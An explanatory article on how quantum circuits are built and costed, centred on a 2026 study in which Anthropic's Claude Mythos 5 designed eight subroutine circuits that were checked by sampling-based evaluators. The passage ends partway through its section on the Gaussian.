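# Eight quantum circuits designed by Claude Mythos 5, compared with the best published designs

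## Why ordinary calculations are expensive on a quantum computer

A quantum circuit is a fixed sequence of basic operations, called gates, on the memory of a quantum computer. In October 2026, four researchers from Harvard University, the AI company Anthropic and the quantum computing company QuEra published circuits for eight tasks, all designed by Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that in seven of the tasks, the new circuit uses less memory than the best earlier design and fewer of the gates that take the most resources to run. In the eighth, a calculation from number theory, the new circuit offers a better trade-off between gates and memory.

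Each of the eight circuits is a subroutine, a fairly ordinary calculation that a larger quantum algorithm needs, such as evaluating a function or decoding a message. Gu and colleagues write that for many practical problems, a small set of such subroutines uses most of the computing resources. A laptop does this kind of arithmetic with very little computing effort, but a quantum computer needs much more because its hardware imposes rules on every calculation, however simple.

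An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which engineers can build from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light (Anthropic, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude*, 2026). A qubit can be in superposition, a combination of 0 and 1. Three qubits can be in a combination of all eight patterns from 000 to 111, and each pattern has a weight called its amplitude. A gate acts on all eight patterns together.

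A quantum computer can apply a calculation to a superposition of every input, but it can't output all the answers, because measuring the qubits yields a single pattern, at random, and destroys the superposition. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up before the qubits are measured. This effect is called interference, and much of the extra work described below is needed to protect it.

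### No branching and no overwriting

Ordinary programs contain many instructions like "if this value is even, do one thing, otherwise do another", and the processor runs only the code that applies. On a quantum computer, the value may be even in some patterns of the superposition and odd in others, and reading the value would collapse the superposition to one pattern. The designer therefore has to include both branches in one fixed sequence of gates, using control qubits to switch each branch on only in the patterns where it applies. Gu and colleagues point out that every branch then adds gates to the circuit, even a branch that matters for only a few inputs.

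Suppose the common case of a calculation takes 50 resource-intensive gates, and a rare case, one input in a thousand, takes 500. An ordinary program would average about 50 operations per input, but a quantum circuit must include the gates for both cases, 550 in total, plus any that the controls add. Similarly, if a loop usually stops after ten rounds but sometimes needs forty, the circuit must contain all forty. If the larger algorithm can tolerate a small share of wrong answers, the designer can sometimes leave out the gates for rare inputs. In the first example, this would reduce the count from 550 to 50, and the circuit would fail on 0.1% of inputs.

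Ordinary programs also overwrite data. Setting x to 7 erases the previous value of x. Quantum gates cannot do this, because every operation on qubits other than measurement or resetting is reversible, meaning the output alone determines the input. Even a plain AND is not reversible. If the AND of two bits is 0, the bits may have been 00, 01 or 10.

The Toffoli gate avoids the difficulty by keeping its inputs. It flips a target bit only if two input bits are both 1. If the target starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the inputs, and applying the gate again resets it to 0. IBM Quantum's *Classical computations on quantum computers*, a lesson from an online course, shows how to rebuild any ordinary logic circuit from Toffoli gates and two simpler gates, the NOT and the controlled-NOT, which flips one bit if another is 1. The translation is mechanical, but it needs one fresh working qubit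 for every AND, every OR and every copied bit in the original circuit, so a long calculation needs a great many qubits.

### Clearing up after a calculation

A temporary working qubit of this kind is called an ancilla, and the circuit must return it to its starting state before the end. For example, three qubits might hold the bits a, b and c, and a fourth, r, must flip only if all three are 1. A Toffoli gate has only two controls, so the designer first computes the AND of a and b into an ancilla, then uses the ancilla and c as controls to flip r, and finally clears the ancilla.

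| Step | Ancilla holds | Toffoli gates so far | Qubits in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing yet | 0 | 4 |
| Toffoli from a and b onto the ancilla | a AND b | 1 | 5 |
| Toffoli from the ancilla and c onto r | a AND b | 2 | 5 |
| Toffoli from a and b onto the ancilla again | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The answer is in r after two gates. The last gate reverses the first so that the ancilla is clean again, which is called uncomputing. The circuit has a Toffoli count of 3 and a peak of 5 qubits, the largest number in use at once.

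Skipping the last step can ruin the result of a quantum algorithm, although it would be harmless if the circuit stood alone and its input were a single definite pattern. For example, a Hadamard gate turns a qubit at 0 into the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. A second Hadamard returns it to 0 with certainty, because the two routes that lead to 1 have opposite signs and cancel. Suppose that between the two Hadamards a controlled-NOT copies the qubit's value onto an ancilla, and the ancilla is not cleared afterward. The two qubits are then entangled, in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and the second Hadamard turns this into (|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2. Measuring the main qubit now gives 1 half the time. The routes to 1 no longer cancel, because the ancilla is 0 on one of them and 1 on the other.

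Larger calculations can use a standard method, which *Measurement-based uncomputation of quantum circuits for modular arithmetic* (Luongo, Miti and colleagues, 2024) traces to a 1973 paper by Charles Bennett. The computer runs the circuit, copies the answer onto spare qubits with controlled-NOTs, then runs the whole circuit backwards. Everything except the copied answer returns to its starting state. The method always works, but it doubles the number of gates in the calculation and needs extra qubits for the copy.

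Later designs need fewer Toffolis. Gidney's *Halving the cost of quantum addition* removes the third Toffoli from the small example by measuring the ancilla, which leaves the three-bit circuit with a Toffoli count of 2. The outcome is random and reveals nothing about a or b, and in half the cases a simple correcting gate follows. Adding two long numbers uses one such temporary AND for each carried digit, so the method roughly halves the Toffoli count there. It saves less when the temporary bit comes from a large circuit instead of a single AND. Luongo and colleagues show that the measurement then avoids the clearing circuit in half the cases, but in the other half the circuit must still run in full.

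### Keeping values or computing them again

Uncomputing also gives the designer a choice about when to clear, and this is where qubits and gates pull against each other. Imagine a calculation in four stages, each of which takes the previous stage's result and produces a new one. Every result fills 10 qubits, as does the original input, and every stage costs 100 Toffoli gates to run, forwards or backwards. (The numbers are invented, and the measurement trick is set aside.)

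The simplest plan keeps every result until stage 4 has finished. It runs stages 1 to 4, then clears the results of stages 3, 2 and 1 by running each of those stages backwards. That makes seven runs, or 700 Toffoli gates. At the peak, the input and all four results occupy 50 qubits.

Another plan uses fewer qubits by clearing results early. The circuit runs stages 1 and 2, then clears result 1, since stage 3 uses only result 2. It then runs stages 3 and 4 and clears result 3. Clearing result 2 means running stage 2 backwards, which requires result 1, so the circuit computes result 1 again, uses it to clear result 2, and then clears it again. This plan takes nine runs, or 900 Toffoli gates, and never holds more than the input and three results, which is 40 qubits. It uses 10 fewer qubits than the previous plan but 200 more gates.

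Computer scientists study such schedules as "pebbling games", in which a pebble marks each value currently in memory and the player may add or remove a pebble only when the value before it also has one. Software can do some of this planning. *Reqomp* (2024) presents a method that automatically adds the uncomputing steps to a given circuit, under a limit on qubits or gates. In the paper's evaluation, the method reduced the number of ancillas by up to 96%. However, these schedules take the stages of the calculation as given. Larger savings may need different stages, such as ones that leave less to clear.

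### Logical qubits and the price of a Toffoli

The examples so far have counted Toffoli gates but not NOTs or controlled-NOTs because of how error correction works. Quantum computers built to date have hundreds to thousands of error-prone qubits, according to Anthropic. Long calculations need far more reliable ones, so engineers plan to spread the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many unreliable physical qubits. They would check the physical qubits constantly for faults.

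Each logical qubit requires many physical qubits. In the surface code, a widely studied scheme that lays qubits out on a flat grid, the number depends on the code distance d, which is roughly the number of physical faults it takes to corrupt a logical qubit unnoticed. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard requirement as 2(d + 1)² physical qubits for each logical qubit that takes part in a computation. That is 1,568 physical qubits at distance 27, which the paper cites as the upper end of what a common chemistry benchmark would need. The paper's own work lowers this figure. From here on, qubit counts refer to logical qubits unless stated otherwise.

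Error correction also changes the relative difficulty of gates. NOT and controlled-NOT are fairly easy to carry out on logical qubits, but the Toffoli gate and the T gate, a small rotation from which engineers can build a Toffoli, are harder. They need magic states, which are special quantum states that the machine prepares in advance and uses up as it runs. According to *A New State in Quantum Computing*, a post by the quantum computer maker Quantinuum, preparing magic states accounts for most of the physical qubits and running time in many estimates. Newer methods of preparing them need fewer resources, but the Toffoli count is still a common first measure of a circuit's work. Some papers count T gates instead. In Gidney's construction, one temporary AND uses four T gates.

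A designer cannot simply leave out Toffolis. Circuits made only of NOTs and controlled-NOTs can flip bits and combine them by exclusive-or, but they cannot compute an AND, and so they cannot multiply two numbers or compare them. Making a step conditional can also introduce Toffolis. Adding a control to a NOT gives a controlled-NOT, which takes few resources, but adding another control gives a Toffoli, which takes many more.

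### Looking values up in a table

Looking up a result sometimes takes fewer resources than calculating it. A circuit called quantum read-only memory, or QROM, performs such lookups. The designer fixes a table of ordinary data in advance, one register of qubits holds an address, and the circuit writes the matching entry into another register. If the address is in superposition, each address in the superposition is paired with its own entry.

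Despite its name, QROM stores its table in the sequence of gates rather than in a memory chip. The circuit cannot jump to one address, so it needs gates for all of them. According to Luongo and colleagues, a lookup in a table of L entries takes L Toffoli gates. The loaded entry must later be cleared, like any other temporary value. Running the lookup backwards to clear it would take another L Toffolis, but using measurement reduces this to about √L. For a table of 1,024 entries, loading a value takes 1,024 Toffolis and clearing it with measurement takes about 32.

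Here too, extra qubits can replace some gates. *Trading T gates for dirty qubits in state preparation and unitary synthesis* describes a circuit for loading arbitrary data that uses fewer T gates when it has more qubits. These can be "dirty" qubits, which the circuit borrows from another part of the computation and returns with their data unchanged. Designers therefore also have to balance the size of a table, since a bigger one may replace some arithmetic but each added entry requires more gates or qubits.

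### Comparing one design with another

One way to compare circuits is to multiply each one's Toffoli count by its peak number of qubits. The product is the circuit's combined cost, and lower is better. The table gives it for the two plans for the four-stage calculation, here called A and B, and for a third invented design, C.

| Design | Toffoli count | Peak qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
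| A: keep every result | 700 | 50 | 35,000 |
| B: clear early and recompute | 900 | 40 | 36,000 |
| C | 950 | 45 | 42,750 |

Design B does the same job as design C with fewer Toffolis and fewer qubits, so nobody who has B would have a reason to build C. Design A scores slightly better than B on the combined measure of Toffolis and qubits, but B would run on a machine with 45 logical qubits and A would not. A and B form the trade-off frontier, the set of designs for which no other design uses both fewer Toffolis and fewer qubits.

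Published circuits show the same pattern. Modular addition, in which the sum wraps around at a fixed number as hours do on a clock, has several designs, and Luongo and colleagues give formulas for the number of Toffolis and qubits each needs. For 256-bit numbers, a version based on Gidney's adder needs 896 Toffolis on average and 1,026 qubits. A hybrid that mixes it with an older, more compact adder needs fewer qubits, 770, but more Toffolis, 1,408. A design that follows a layout from 1996 needs more of both than the hybrid, with 4,104 Toffolis and 1,026 qubits, even after Luongo and colleagues improved it.

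The combined cost is also the score that Claude's circuits had to minimise, according to *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), published on the Taiwanese site Yam News. Under this score, a 10% cut in qubits counts as much as a 10% cut in Toffolis. This equal weighting is a convention, and Gu and colleagues say the right score depends on the hardware and the application, according to the same report.

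## How the circuits were proposed, checked and scored

Andi Gu of Harvard led the study as part of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program, mentored by Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at the company. Their co-authors were Susanne Yelin of Harvard and Mikhail Lukin of Harvard and QuEra. The preprint came out on October 15, 2026, and Anthropic published its own account the next day. Anthropic makes the model and also helped test it, but 林 reports that the task descriptions, circuits and testing programs are all public, so outsiders can check the results.

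For each task, the researchers gave Claude a specification in plain language and an evaluator, a separate program that checks and scores each proposed circuit. The specification states what the circuit receives, what it must return, how precise the answer must be and how often the circuit may fail. The public code also includes reference functions, which are ordinary programs that compute the right answers.

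### Proposing and revising a circuit

Claude proposes a circuit by writing a Python program that generates its gates. The evaluator tests the circuit and returns a score and any errors. Claude then revises the design and resubmits it. According to 林, the search explores several approaches at once and keeps the useful candidates.

Suppose, for example, that Claude's first working circuit scores 35,000. It tries a shorter version, and the evaluator reports that an ancilla is still at 1 on some inputs. Claude adds the missing gates, and the repaired circuit scores 31,000. Meanwhile, a candidate based on a different algorithm scores only 40,000, but the search may keep it anyway, because later changes could improve it more. (These numbers are invented.)

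Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an evolutionary search. *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery*, a conference abstract about a similar system, describes the cycle as mutation, evaluation and selection. In older evolutionary searches, a mutation was usually a small random change to a program. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve began using language models to make the mutations. A language model can rewrite half the program or replace its algorithm with another known algorithm. IBM Research has used OpenEvolve, a library that builds on techniques from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, to look for new error-correcting codes.

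This freedom is the main difference from earlier software for improving circuits. Gu and colleagues explain that automated optimisers usually apply a fixed list of rewriting rules known to preserve the circuit's function. For example, the software can delete two NOT gates in a row because they cancel. The result is guaranteed to be correct if the original was, but it's still a variation on the original. Claude's proposals have no such guarantee, so the search needs a fast and reliable way to reject wrong circuits.

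Antipov (2026) reports in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab, that people did not step in during the ordinary rounds. They set the starting conditions and occasionally asked Claude to widen its search. With this help, the search on the elliptic-curve task took about 53 hours.

Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own". That seems fair for the design work, but people specified the problems and decided what the circuits would be scored on. The requests to search more widely may also have mattered, since a search that keeps refining its best candidate can miss a better approach.

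### Simulating one input at a time

A general simulation of a quantum circuit has to store an amplitude for every pattern of bits. For 40 qubits that is about a trillion amplitudes, and each additional qubit doubles the number. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Google Quantum AI, puts the limit for checking general circuits on an ordinary computer at roughly 40 qubits, and some of Claude's circuits use hundreds.

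The evaluator can still test them because Claude builds its circuits from a restricted set of operations. If the input is a single bit pattern, such as 0110, these operations never turn it into a superposition of several patterns. A Toffoli gate, for example, either flips a bit or leaves it alone. The simulator therefore needs to store only one bit for each qubit, plus a sign.

A pattern's amplitude can be positive or negative, and this sign is the simplest case of what physicists call a phase. Flipping the sign makes no difference if someone measures the qubits immediately, but it does affect interference, so a circuit that returns the right bits with the wrong signs could ruin the larger algorithm.

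The evaluator checks that the output is right, the phase is right and every ancilla has returned to 0. The three-bit circuit from the previous section shows why it needs all three checks. That circuit flips r only if a, b and c are all 1, and it uses an ancilla to hold the AND of a and b. Suppose a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and r = 0. Then r should stay at 0.

| Version of the circuit | Final r | Final ancilla | Sign | Result |
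|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three Toffolis | 0 | 0 | + | Pass |
| Last Toffoli left out | 0 | 1 | + | Fail |
| Ancilla measured, correcting gate left out | 0 | 0 | + or −, at random | Fails half the time |
| Ancilla measured, correcting gate included | 0 | 0 | + | Pass |

All four versions give the right value of r, so a test of the output alone would accept the two faulty ones. Both faults appear only when a and b are both 1, as they are in a quarter of the possible inputs. If a is 0, for example, the ancilla stays at 0 and all four versions pass.

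These tests use definite inputs, while the larger algorithm will run the circuit on superpositions. Quantum gates are linear, so they treat each pattern in a superposition as they would treat it alone. A circuit that handles every pattern correctly, including its sign, will therefore handle every superposition correctly.

The method is also fast. Khattar and colleagues built a simulator called kickmix, which ran 102,400 test inputs through a decoding circuit in 150 seconds on one processor core. At such speeds, a search can test many candidates.

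### What a passed test proves

A program can test a circuit with three input bits on all eight possible inputs. A circuit that takes two 256-bit numbers has far too many possible inputs, so the evaluator has to test a random sample. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the circuit is always right, but it does put a probable upper limit on how often the circuit is wrong.

If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs, it passes one random test with probability 1 − ε and N independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^N. When ε is 0.003% and N is 100,000, the probability of passing every test is about 5%. So if a circuit passes all 100,000 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.003% of inputs.

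That confidence level applies to a single circuit tested once. A search may test thousands of candidates, and about one in twenty circuits with a failure rate of 0.003% would pass by luck. Khattar and colleagues therefore use a far stricter standard, which limits the chance of wrongly passing a bad circuit to 1 in 2^128. Under this standard, 102,400 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The researchers also generate the test inputs from the submitted file and a secret value, so changing a single gate produces new inputs and nobody can fit a circuit to a known test.

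Many algorithms can tolerate a few errors, so some of the eight tasks include a failure budget, the share of inputs on which the circuit is allowed to be wrong. Designers can use this budget to leave out gates needed only for rare inputs or to drop the smallest digits of a number. 林 reports that the evaluator for elliptic-curve point addition runs 100,000 samples and accepts up to 20 failures, or 0.02%.

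Chance affects the result for circuits near the threshold. A circuit with a true failure rate of 0.01% would almost always pass this test, one at exactly 0.02% would pass slightly more than half the time, and one at 0.03% would pass about 4% of the time.

When a circuit runs on a superposition, a small failure rate can change measurement probabilities by more than the rate itself. Khattar and colleagues prove that if a circuit fails on a share ε of inputs, the probability of any later measurement result changes by at most 2√ε. The square root appears because probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. For a failure rate of 0.003% the limit is about 1.1 percentage points, and for 0.02% it is about 2.8. These are worst cases for one use of the circuit. Errors can build up if an algorithm uses the circuit many times, so the failure rate it can tolerate depends partly on the number of uses.

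The guarantee also requires the test inputs to follow the same distribution as the inputs in the real algorithm. For example, a division circuit that fails only when the divisor is below 100 would pass a test on random 256-bit divisors, because they are almost never that small. But it would give wrong answers most of the time in an algorithm that mostly divides by numbers below 100.

### Errors that random tests miss

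Published circuits by human designers can contain mistakes too. Papa (2025), in *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits*, found four in Daniel Litinski's 2023 circuit for point addition, which combines two points on an elliptic curve to get a third. Litinski meant the circuit to be exact, but in rare cases it failed to clear some of its ancillas or cleared them wrongly.

One mistake was in how the circuit cleared a flag. The circuit sets the flag when the two points have the same x-coordinate, because the usual slope formula would then divide by zero, and it uses a slope computed in advance instead. To clear the flag later, it checks whether the slope in memory equals the precomputed one. This works only if no ordinary slope has that value, but one can, and the flag then ends up wrong. In another case, clearing the slope required dividing by zero, so the slope stayed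 in memory. The third mistake was that the circuit could confuse points with a coordinate of 0 with the special point it writes as (0, 0). The last was that the circuit compared values before it had finished computing them.

Papa found these problems by rebuilding the circuit in Qualtran, a software library that raises an error if a program releases a qubit that isn't at 0. The tests used 12 points from a small textbook curve, where numbers often match by chance. With random 256-bit numbers, the odds of a particular match are around 1 in 10^77, so 100,000 samples at full size would almost certainly not include one. Small versions of a circuit can therefore expose some mistakes that random tests of the full version miss.

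The repairs need one more ancilla and 18n − 5 more Toffolis, where n is the number of bits. For 256-bit numbers, that adds 4,603 Toffolis to a circuit whose main part uses about 8.3 million. An evaluator that allowed a 0.02% failure rate would have accepted the unrepaired circuit, because its mistakes affect so few inputs.

Other rare errors matter more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study much larger circuits in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* and store them in the file format that Gu and colleagues introduced. Some registers in these circuits are slightly too small for the largest possible values, so a number overflows about once in 10 billion runs. A tester would need around 30 billion random runs for a 95% chance of seeing an overflow. Li and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of an overflow and used simulation to check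 the rest of the circuit.

A formal proof can cover every input. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes agents that must prove their quantum programs correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude used Lean for some of the mathematics behind its elliptic-curve design, but the check of the complete circuit still relies on sampling.

### Choosing what to compare with

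The size of an improvement depends on the baseline, the earlier design a new circuit is compared with. Gu and colleagues use the state of the art as the baseline for each of the seven tasks in which both counts fell. 林 reports that point addition has no single baseline because some earlier designs use fewer gates and others use fewer qubits. The task description therefore doesn't give an overall factor of improvement.

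Baselines can also differ from the new circuits in their aims. A circuit designed to use as few Toffolis as possible may use many extra qubits, and so do poorly on a score that counts both. An exact circuit has to handle rare inputs that a failure budget would let it ignore. Handling them accounts for less than 0.1% of the Toffolis in Papa's example, but it can add much more when those inputs need extra rounds of a loop or wider registers.

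Counts for the same circuit can also vary with the counting method. Li and colleagues simulated one of Gidney's factoring circuits and found a peak of 1,435 qubits, whereas Gidney's formula gives 1,399 because it leaves out 36 temporary ones. In their own circuits, counting every Toffoli in the finished gate list gave totals 1.0% to 2.4% higher than a common shortcut for estimating how many Toffolis addition needs. Differences of this size would matter for a gain of 3%, but they can't explain a circuit that is several times smaller.

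A large gain may also partly reflect how little work had gone into improving the baseline. Khattar and colleagues report that their own AI agents found significant improvements on published designs for three tasks, one of which, Reed-Solomon decoding, is also among Claude's eight. They also describe a public competition in which more than 100 participants, most with no background in quantum computing, used AI coding agents to cut the Toffoli count of elliptic-curve circuits roughly in half. The best published circuit for a task may therefore be far from the best possible one.

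The search ranked circuits by combined cost, but the top-ranked circuit may need more qubits than a particular machine has, as designs A and B showed. This is one reason for Gu and colleagues' caveat about hardware.

The score also leaves out running time, which can differ between two circuits with the same Toffoli count if one allows more gates to run at once. Nor does it include the overhead of error correction, which depends on the machine. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) works directly at the level of physical qubits, using a language model to search for circuits and checking exactly whether they tolerate faults.

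In seven of the eight tasks, the new circuit has lower Toffoli and qubit counts than the best published design, so it scores better however the two counts are weighted. The weighting changes only the size of the gain. For point addition, the weighting can change which design is best.

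## Two numerical functions: the HHL rotation and the Gaussian

Two of Claude's circuits each compute a smooth function of an input number. One computes a rotation angle for the HHL algorithm, which solves systems of linear equations. The other computes the Gaussian, or bell curve, for simulations in chemistry. According to press reports on the study, the HHL circuit's combined resource use is 32 times lower than its baseline's, and the Gaussian circuit's is 39 times lower, the largest reduction for any task that already had a published design. Křelina's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, published on the Czech site Lupa.cz, reports reductions from about 4 times to more than 9,100 times across all eight tasks.

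According to IBM's *Simulating classical computations*, when an ordinary logic circuit is rebuilt from quantum gates, the resources it needs grow with input length at about the same rate as before. But two circuits with the same growth rate can still differ in the resources they need by a large constant factor, such as 39.

### Fixed-point numbers and multiplication

Circuits of this kind often store numbers in fixed-point form, where a register holds a whole number and the designer decides in advance where the binary point goes. With eight fractional bits, the whole number k stands for k/256, so 1.5 is 384/256, or 01.10000000 in binary. Rounding to the nearest available value changes a number by at most 1/512, about 0.002. Each extra fractional bit halves the maximum error but adds a qubit to every register that holds such a number.

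Ordinary computers usually do scientific arithmetic in floating point, where the point moves to suit the size of the number. On a quantum computer, numbers in the same superposition may differ in size, so a floating-point circuit would need controlled gates for every possible shift. Fixed-point arithmetic avoids these gates because the point doesn't move.

Adding two n-bit numbers with Gidney's method takes about n Toffolis. Multiplying them takes far more, because the circuit does long multiplication. For each bit of one number, it adds a shifted copy of the other if that bit is 1. Gidney's controlled adder, which adds only when a control qubit is 1, uses about 8n T gates, the equivalent of 2n temporary ANDs. A multiplication needs n of these additions, or about 2n² Toffolis. That is 128 for 8-bit numbers and nine times as many, 1,152, for 24-bit numbers. Designers can skip part of this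 work when they plan to discard the lowest digits of the product, but the count still grows quadratically.

### Balancing tables against polynomials

A circuit can avoid multiplication by using QROM to look up the answer in a table with one entry for every possible input. For the Gaussian of numbers between 0 and 4, the table has 1,024 entries with eight fractional bits and about 67 million with 24. The lookup needs one Toffoli per entry.

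A common alternative is to divide the range into pieces and approximate the function on each piece with a simple polynomial. Suppose there are 32 pieces, each 1/8 wide, and each polynomial is a straight line. The input 1.5625 is 01.10010000 in binary. Its first five bits, 01100, are the number 12, and piece 12 runs from 1.5 to 1.625. The remaining bits give the input's distance from the start of the piece, which is 0.0625. QROM loads the line's slope and its height at the start of piece 12, and the circuit multiplies the slope by the distance and adds the height.

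A line that meets the curve at both ends of the piece starts at 0.1054 and has a slope of −0.2727. At 1.5625 it gives 0.0884, which rounds to 23/256, but the true value is 0.0870, which rounds to 22/256. Lowering the line by 0.0007 spreads the error evenly above and below the curve, and the circuit then returns 22/256. This design has 32 table entries instead of 1,024, but needs one multiplication and one addition.

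Higher-degree polynomials fit the curve over wider pieces, so they need fewer lookup-table entries but more multiplications. The table below gives rough estimates for the Gaussian between 0 and 4, assuming pieces of equal width and an approximation error of at most half the last binary place. The Toffoli counts include one for each lookup-table entry and 2n² for each multiplication, but leave out additions and clearing.

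| Method | Multiplications | Entries at 8 bits | Toffolis at 8 bits | Entries at 24 bits | Toffolis at 24 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every value | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 67,108,864 | 67,108,864 |
| Straight lines | 1 | 32 | 160 | 8,192 | 9,344 |
| Quadratics | 2 | 16 | 272 | 512 | 2,816 |
| Cubics | 3 | 8 | 392 | 128 | 3,584 |

Straight lines are the best choice at 8 bits and quadratics are best at 24, so a design that suits one precision can be a poor choice at another. Comparing two circuits means little unless both must meet the same accuracy.

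Clearing intermediate results raises both estimates. To evaluate a cubic a + bu + cu² + du³, a circuit can compute c + du, multiply the result by u and add b, then multiply by u again and add a. The two intermediate results, at 24 bits each, occupy 48 qubits. Clearing them by reversing the steps that computed them takes two more multiplications, which raises the estimate from 3,584 Toffolis to 5,888. The quadratic has only one intermediate result, and its estimate rises to 3,968.

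Careful designs can do considerably better than these figures. With 512 pieces, for example, nine of the 26 input bits select the piece, so the distance u has only 17 bits. Multiplying a 24-bit number by u then takes 17 controlled additions, or about 816 Toffolis instead of 1,152. A designer can also make the pieces narrow where the function bends sharply and wide where it is nearly straight, although the circuit then needs extra gates to find which piece contains the input.

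Spare qubits can reduce the number of gates needed to load data, but they help less when the score is gates multiplied by qubits, because halving the gates by doubling the qubits leaves the score unchanged. *Trading T gates for dirty qubits in state preparation and unitary synthesis* uses borrowed qubits to prepare a state from a list of N numbers with fewer T gates. When the number of borrowed qubits grows in proportion to k, the main part of the T-gate count falls as N/k, but a second part grows with k and eventually becomes the larger of the two.

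### The angle in the HHL algorithm

Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published the HHL algorithm in 2009. It solves equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown list. The output is a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x, so a user can measure some properties of the solution but can't read off the whole solution directly.

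The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A stretches or shrinks without turning. Each eigenvector's stretch factor is its eigenvalue λ. If b points along an eigenvector, the solution is b divided by λ. For the matrices that HHL handles, any other b is a sum of parts along different eigenvectors, and the algorithm must divide each part by its own λ.

For example, the matrix of the equations 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1 and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0 has eigenvalue 1 along the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0.5 along (1, −1). The right-hand side, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Dividing the first part by 1 leaves it unchanged, and dividing the second by 0.5 doubles it. The sum is (1.5, −0.5), which solves both equations.

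According to the tutorial from Monash Emerging Tech, HHL first uses phase estimation to write each eigenvalue into a register of qubits. The resulting superposition pairs λ = 1 in the register with the first part of b, and λ = 0.5 with the second. HHL then applies controlled rotations that invert the eigenvalues, and runs phase estimation backwards to clear the register.

The inversion needs a rotation because quantum gates keep the total probability at 1, so no gate can multiply one part of a state by 2. HHL instead adds a qubit, here called the flag, and rotates it from 0 until its amplitude for 1 is C/λ, where the constant C is small enough that C/λ never exceeds 1. If measuring the flag then gives 1, the parts of the state that remain have the weights 1/λ that the solution requires.

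With C = 0.25, the part with λ = 0.5 needs an amplitude of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This amplitude is the sine of the rotation angle, so the angle is 30 degrees. Many programming libraries list this as a 60-degree rotation because they define the gate by twice the angle. The part with λ = 1 needs an amplitude of 0.25 and an angle of about 14.5 degrees. The two parts have equal weight in b, so the flag gives 1 with probability (0.5² + 0.25²)/2, or about 16%, and otherwise the attempt fails. Choosing C = 0.5 would raise the probability to 62.5%.

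The function to compute is therefore θ = arcsin(C/λ), the angle whose sine is C/λ. Once a register holds θ in binary, each of its bits can switch on a fixed rotation of the flag. If eight bits express θ as a fraction of 90 degrees, the closest value to 30 degrees is 85/256 of 90, or 29.88 degrees, which gives an amplitude of 0.498 instead of 0.5. The rotations put the flag into superposition, so Gu and colleagues' evaluator cannot simulate them, but the arithmetic that turns λ into θ can be built from operations it can simulate.

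This function is awkward because it becomes very steep near the smallest eigenvalues. With eight fractional bits and C = 0.25, raising λ from 128/256 to 129/256 lowers the angle from 30 to 29.74 degrees, while raising it from 64/256 to 65/256 lowers the angle from 90 to 79.9 degrees. Polynomial pieces in the steep region must therefore be much narrower than elsewhere or have a higher degree.

How much this steepness matters depends on whether the task requires a accurate angle or an accurate amplitude. HHL needs an accurate amplitude, which barely changes with the angle near 90 degrees. A one-degree error changes the amplitude by about 0.015 at 30 degrees but only about 0.003 at 80. Uniform accuracy in the angle is therefore harder to achieve than uniform accuracy in the amplitude, and a circuit built for the first requirement would look wasteful in a comparison based on the second.

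A designer must also either compute C/λ and then its arcsin, or approximate arcsin(C/λ) directly. The two-step method can use existing circuits for division and arcsin, but C/λ occupies a register until the circuit clears it. A direct approximation doesn't need to store C/λ, but it has to be made specifically for this function and the chosen value of C.

Another approach leaves out the arithmetic. *Approximative lookup tables and arbitrary function rotations for facilitating NISQ implementations* describes circuits that rotate the target qubit directly, using the bits of the input as controls. (NISQ machines are today's noisy quantum computers, which lack full error correction.) The paper calls arithmetic a particularly resource-demanding part of HHL in small-scale settings, and it shortens the circuits further by approximation. This approach suits small inputs because the number of rotations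 can grow quickly with the number of bits. A cubic function can need a separate rotation for every bit, pair of bits and group of three, which means up to 92 rotations for 8 bits and up to 2,625 for 25 bits, many of them with three controls.

Experiments with HHL are still small. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase had run it on trapped-ion processors with error-corrected logical qubits. They used some fault-tolerant components but did not show that the full computation was fault-tolerant. The circuits in Gu and colleagues' study are meant for larger machines that would run the arithmetic with high precision on many logical qubits.

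The combined measure is the Toffoli count multiplied by the qubit count, so its 32-fold reduction is the product of the reductions in each. Both counts fell, so neither fell by the full 32 times. The Toffoli count probably fell further, because a function circuit must hold both its input and its output, which takes at least 48 qubits at 24 bits each. If an earlier design used 200 qubits (an invented figure), a redesign could reduce that by at most about 4.2 times, and the Toffoli count would have to fall by at least 7.7 times to reach the combined factor of 32.

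### The Gaussian

The Gaussian function here is e^(−x²), where e is about 2.718. It equals 1 at x = 0 and falls toward 0 on both sides. Chemists often describe the cloud of electrons around an atom as a sum of Gaussians, because these are easy to multiply and integrate. A quantum computer that represents electrons on a grid of positions may have to evaluate a Gaussian at every grid point, which it can do in superposition.

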